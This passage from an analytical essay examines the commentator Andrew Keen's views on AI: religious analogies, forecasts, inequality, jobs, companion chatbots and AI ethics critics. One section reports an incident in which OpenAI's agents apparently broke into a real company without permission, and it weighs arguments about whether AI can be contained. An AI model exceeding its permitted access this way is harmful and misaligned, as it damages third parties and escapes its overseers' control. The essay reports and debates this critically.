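On 8 September, the same week as Coxon's post, Keen published an interview with the critic Adam Kirsch, who has written a book about why people believe in aliens. Kirsch argues that belief in flying saucers serves some of the purposes of religion. People who would once have seen miracles or demons now see spacecraft, which give them a vocabulary for experiences they can't explain and a community to share them with. In *Is That Really a Flying Saucer?* (2026), Keen says he suggested to Kirsch that the transcendental creatures may already have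 arrived, because "we've built them ourselves" in the form of AI. Kirsch agreed that AI is a kind of nonhuman mind. Geoffrey Hinton had used the same image with Keen a year earlier, but as a warning about an invasion, whereas Keen's version has more to do with awe.

Two months later, Keen wrote about Sam Kestenbaum and the Americans who use ChatGPT to reach spirits. He suspects AI, he writes there, of being "a digital replica of traditional faith". The remark isn't about doomers, though it could be mistaken for a criticism of them. Kestenbaum's subjects don't think the machine is alive, let alone that it will kill anyone. They think the spirits were always there and that a chatbot is a faster way to reach them than a Ouija board.

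Keen's religious comparisons are therefore less even-handed than they first appear. He makes his own comparisons between hope about AI and religion, as with the seminary and the choir. He comes closest to comparing fear of AI to religion when he agrees with Teare's joke about Amodei's religious upbringing. Jarvis, by contrast, seriously calls the people who both build and fear AI "cultists".

The comparison does help explain why people on both sides are so confident about a future nobody has seen, and why the subject gives some of them a sense of purpose. The stories are also similar, since in each a greater intelligence is about to arrive and either save people or destroy them. A person who finds such a story satisfying may accept it on thin evidence, which is a good reason to check the evidence.

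Explaining why people believe something doesn't show whether it is true. Kirsch can treat belief in flying saucers as a matter of psychology because he has already satisfied himself that there are none. If one landed in front of the White House, his account of why people wanted to believe in them might still be true, but it would no longer be the interesting part. Someone who wants to explain away the fear of AI in the same way first has to show, by other means, that there is nothing to fear. Keen's suggestion to Kirsch makes this harder, because AI, unlike the other aliens they discuss, exists.

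## How does he weigh the harms happening now?

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness*, a forecast of the next decade of AI. He extrapolated from trends in computing power and algorithms and concluded that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. In his forecast, many copies of such a system would then speed up AI research, and superintelligence would follow soon afterwards. Keen, introducing a Keen On America episode about the essay, wrote that Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence "inevitably" by 2027, which is more certain and a little earlier than what Aschenbrenner forecast.

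Aschenbrenner also claimed that "you can see the future first in San Francisco". Keen, who lives there, replied that he sees "excessive wealth, massive homelessness and the super stupidity of a liberal ruling class".

This is a pretty good answer to the boast. Living near the laboratories doesn't make anyone wise, and earlier technology booms made San Francisco rich without housing everyone in it, which is a reason to doubt that the wealth from AI will spread by itself. But Keen's answer doesn't rebut the forecast. Aschenbrenner was extrapolating trends in computing, and homelessness on Market Street has no bearing on how fast a model improves. If Keen is right about the ruling class, superintelligence is more worrying, because its members would have to deal with it.

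Later in 2024, Keen interviewed Gary Marcus about *Taming Silicon Valley*. Marcus complains that billionaires such as Sam Altman are building an AI future that works for them and not for everyone else. In his introduction on Keen On America, Keen calls Marcus "prescient" and raises no objection. The next day, Keith Teare took up Marcus's theme of human agency, telling Keen that optimism alone is a "false God" and that people have a responsibility to build a better future. Keen wrote "Perhaps" on Keen On America, but objected that this future depends on "the whims of imminent trillionaires like Elon Musk", whose wealth and power he said were overtaking those of most countries.

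Keen was exaggerating again, since Musk can't tax anyone or raise an army. But his objection does show a weakness in Teare's advice, because hardly anyone has the money to build a leading AI model. Keen's worry looked less far-fetched a few months later, when Musk was cutting federal agencies for President Trump.

### Rich people and powerful people

Keen does not object to wealth itself. In September 2026 he interviewed the economist Eric Zwick about the three million Americans who own private businesses and are worth $5 million or more, such as dentists and beer distributors. Keen saw them as proof that the American Dream is alive, and thought that only "ideologues resentful of other people's success" would call them evil. Two days later, in the notes to *Eight Profiles in Cowardice*, he was harder on Jeff Bezos, whom the journalist Jacob Weisberg accuses of giving in to Trump to protect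 his space company. Keen found this sad, if true, because Bezos has enough billions "to do whatever he wants". Neither interview was about AI, but they suggest that Keen cares more about what people do with their power than how much money they have.

In April 2026 Teare reported that Altman's favourite future was one in which AI makes everyone much better off but also makes inequality worse, which gave Keen an easy target. The introduction on Keen On America concludes that "even optimism, in Silicon Valley, ends in more inequality". If the poorest people really do become much richer, the best objection to the inequality is that very large fortunes also buy influence over the rules everyone else lives under.

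As a remedy, Teare proposes a "human wealth fund" modelled on Norway's, which invests the country's oil money on behalf of its citizens. Keen reports the idea without assessing it. The fund could give people an income from AI, but whether it gave them any say in what the companies build would depend on who voted its shares.

An argument about Dario Amodei in early 2026 tested Keen's suspicion of powerful executives. Amodei had refused to let the US Department of War use Anthropic's best technology for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In *Is Anthropic Wrong?* (2026), Teare argues that a vendor should not set government policy through a sales contract. Keen was more sympathetic to Amodei, whom he saw as taking a political stand against Trump when Congress had been pushed aside.

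This is awkward for Keen, who complains about the whims of tech moguls, because nobody elected Amodei either. His position is consistent if his real concern is unchecked power, whoever holds it, because Anthropic was one of the few checks available at the time. But a safeguard that depends on one chief executive's conscience is weak.

### Work, and the ability to think

Keen has used his own work as an example of how AI affects jobs. On 15 February 2025 he and Teare discussed an essay by the investor Elizabeth Yin, who argues that nobody's job is safe. According to the transcript on Keen On America (2025), Keen agreed and listed finance, human resources, coding and content. He said he was using AI more and more to summarise his interviews, and added, "I don't need a large editorial staff". He didn't say whether he had let anyone go or had never hired them.

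Keen's clearest first-person statement about present harms comes from a 2025 interview with the Scottish novelist Ewan Morrison. Morrison describes technology as a wedge that begins as a novelty, becomes a dependency and finally replaces other people. He also thinks AI is mostly hype and expects another "AI winter", a collapse in funding and interest like those of past decades. On Keen On America, Keen says he generally shares Morrison's view of Big Tech but thinks there is too much capital and technology for another winter. AI is "already radically changing the nature of education and work", he writes, and the wedge "is going to get seriously painful".

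So Keen thinks the harm has started and will get worse. This is hard to reconcile with his remark to Bruce Schneier, in September of the same year, that AI might turn out to be reassuringly unrevolutionary. He seems undecided about how powerful the technology is, and both kinds of worry depend partly on that, since an AI that can't do much won't take many jobs either.

Keen's concern about job losses goes beyond income. In May 2026 he rejected Teare's vision of a jobless future as boring, even though it provides for everyone. Teare himself had given a better reason a couple of weeks earlier, when he observed that people who lose their work also lose the company of their colleagues. He expects the lasting jobs to be those valued because a human does them, such as nursing, teaching and live performance.

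Keen discussed thinking skills with the technology journalist Jacob Ward, who had warned in a 2022 book that people were handing their choices over to AI. By 2025, Ward was less afraid of robot overlords than of an "Idiocracy", a population too dependent on machines to think for itself. He told Keen that students at Berkeley couldn't tell the difference between reading a book and reading an AI summary of it. Keen asked Anthropic's Claude for a rebuttal, and it called this "anecdotal". On his show, Keen On America, he joked that Claude would say that. Perhaps so, but a story about some students in Berkeley is an anecdote. Ward's worry is plausible because people get worse at most things they stop practising, but measuring the effect would require comparing students who use AI with students who don't.

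### Sweethearts in the machine

Keen has been discussing artificial companions for years. Around the start of 2024 he talked to Eve Herold, who writes about people who love robots. In his one-line description of the conversation on Keen On America, he refers to a "narcissistic echo-chamber culture" in which we fall in love with our robots, "(ie: ourselves)". He also complained about narcissism on the internet in his books.

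He was gentler in April 2026, when his guest was Victoria Hetherington, the Toronto novelist who wrote *The Friend Machine*. Keen's *Friending the Machine* recounts how developers at the companion company Replika changed some code one night in 2023, and thousands of people woke to find their AI partners had turned cold. Hetherington spent months getting to know people who had married their chatbots. She felt sad after every interview, because the empathy was fake and the people were alone. She had been drawn in too, and talked to ChatGPT after arguments with friends until it called her "sweetheart" and invited her to sit beside it.

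The Replika story connects loneliness with power. A company owned the chatbots that thousands of people had relationships with and could alter them all overnight without asking, so the users' distress didn't require an AI with plans of its own.

Some evidence suggests that such companions don't cure loneliness. Fortune (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned first-year university students to text every day for two weeks with a chatbot designed to be an ideal friend, to text with another student, or to keep a journal. Only the students who texted with a person became significantly less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. The experiment was short and doesn't show that the chatbot hurt anyone. Fortune adds that longer-term research has found that people who use AI for companionship end up more isolated. Keen's interviews provide much better evidence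 of how these relationships feel than of how often they do harm.

### Are the dangers human?

In the May 2026 debate, Jonathan Rauch put five worries to Teare: lost jobs, political upheaval, damage to mental health and thinking, malicious users, and an AI that becomes conscious, sets its own agenda and kills everyone. Keen jokingly calls the last "the biggest daddy of all", but the ranking is sensible. Teare and Rauch did not differ much on the other four, which are present harms. Teare accepted that legal, accounting and junior consulting work was already disappearing, and both men feared that people would handle the technology irresponsibly.

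They disagreed about the fifth. Teare repeated his usual point that a statistical engine for words has no awareness and no plan. Rauch replied that a brain is made of "dumb neurons" and a mind emerges from them anyway. Teare then fell back on a different argument, which Keen reports in his longer notes, that an AI sits in a prison and people decide where the doors are. It can send email, for example, only if they give it access.

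Rauch's reply doesn't prove that an AI could be conscious, but the extinction argument doesn't depend on consciousness. A chess program can beat every human player without being aware of anything. Teare's description also omits that after a model has learned from text, engineers train it further by rewarding it for completing tasks, such as fixing software, and that in an agent, the words a model produces can be commands that a computer carries out. Teare knows this, since he told Keen in February 2025 that he had spent most of the week building a team of agents that passed work to one another.

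The Hugging Face break-in that July weakened the prison argument. Teare needs to show that an AI can do only what people have permitted. It isn't enough that an AI can do only what its access makes possible, because that is also true of a burglar. Nobody had permitted OpenAI's models to hack a real company. Teare responded that week that OpenAI had caught, stopped and reported the break-in faster than any regulator could have. This may be a reasonable argument against regulators, but in making it he concedes that something got out.

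His slogan still has some truth in it. People built the agents, gave them tools and failed to contain them, so people are to blame. But the agents can still be dangerous, just as the owner of a dog that bites a child is responsible for the bite and still needs to worry about the dog.

Teare also told Rauch that whenever a big technology has uncertain effects, somebody makes a business out of doubt, as happened with nuclear power and climate change. He granted that the fears wouldn't sell if they weren't reasonable. Climate change is a strange example, because the people who warned about it were right.

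### Is he easier on AI ethics?

Adam Becker, who came on the show in April 2025, is the guest who most directly asks people to stop worrying about superintelligence and focus on how people use and misuse existing AI systems, and on the resources these consume. He grants that these systems have some value but calls them "solutions in search of a problem". He also objects that intelligence isn't a single measurable quantity, connects Silicon Valley's talk about intelligence with eugenics, and says the tech billionaires should spend their money on urgent problems such as climate change. Keen's only recorded pushback on Keen On America is the joke that Becker's book, *More Everything Forever*, should be called *Less Nothing Never*.

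A few weeks later he interviewed the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who used to work at Google, about *The AI Con*. They call language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that the models string words together by probability without understanding them. Teare describes the models in a similar way but concludes that AI is benign, while Bender and Hanna conclude that it is a harmful fraud. On the podcast All Tomorrows, Bender said that there are "some fake imagined harms, but there's real harm being done". She and Hanna want communities to control their own technology, and cite a Māori media organisation that builds language tools.

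Keen opens his notes on Keen On America by asking whether AI is a big scam, then summarises the case that it is, without disputing it. He was even warmer towards the journalist Karen Hao. In *Empire of AI* she compares OpenAI to the East India Company, a private business that extracted wealth from other countries while claiming to civilise them. She points to exploited workers, and to data centres that use scarce drinking water and keep old coal plants running. The introduction on Keen On America includes the line "The parallels are striking." Keen doesn't mention the striking differences, such as the East India Company having its own army.

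Media theorist Douglas Rushkoff told Keen in 2025 that AI depends on hidden workers in countries such as Kenya and the Philippines, and that slowing it down might be the most revolutionary thing to do. Keen relays this on Keen On America without objecting. The show's 2023 notes had called a pause an absurdity, though the words may well be Teare's.

Keen also interviewed Margaret Mitchell, a researcher who has worked at Microsoft and Google, but the short description on Keen On America doesn't indicate how the interview went. A search found no interview with Timnit Gebru, who founded the institute where Hanna works.

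The notes suggest that he is less critical of AI ethics than of the fear of extinction. He has called that fear "ridiculous hysteria" and has said nothing comparable about worries over jobs or monopolies. The difference is smaller in how he treats his guests, since he was also polite to Kristian Rönn. However, a summary written to promote an interview may omit the hardest questions. He is also dismissive of some critics of technology, and praised Hetherington's book for not being the orthodox "(yawn) 'humanist' polemic against the machine".

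Keen's own use of AI gave him one good objection to raise when he met Bender and Hanna, who doubt that AI can replace human workers and call its output "janky". Three months earlier, he had told Teare that AI was the reason he didn't need much of a staff, and he published the list of Bender and Hanna's main points "with a little help from Claude".
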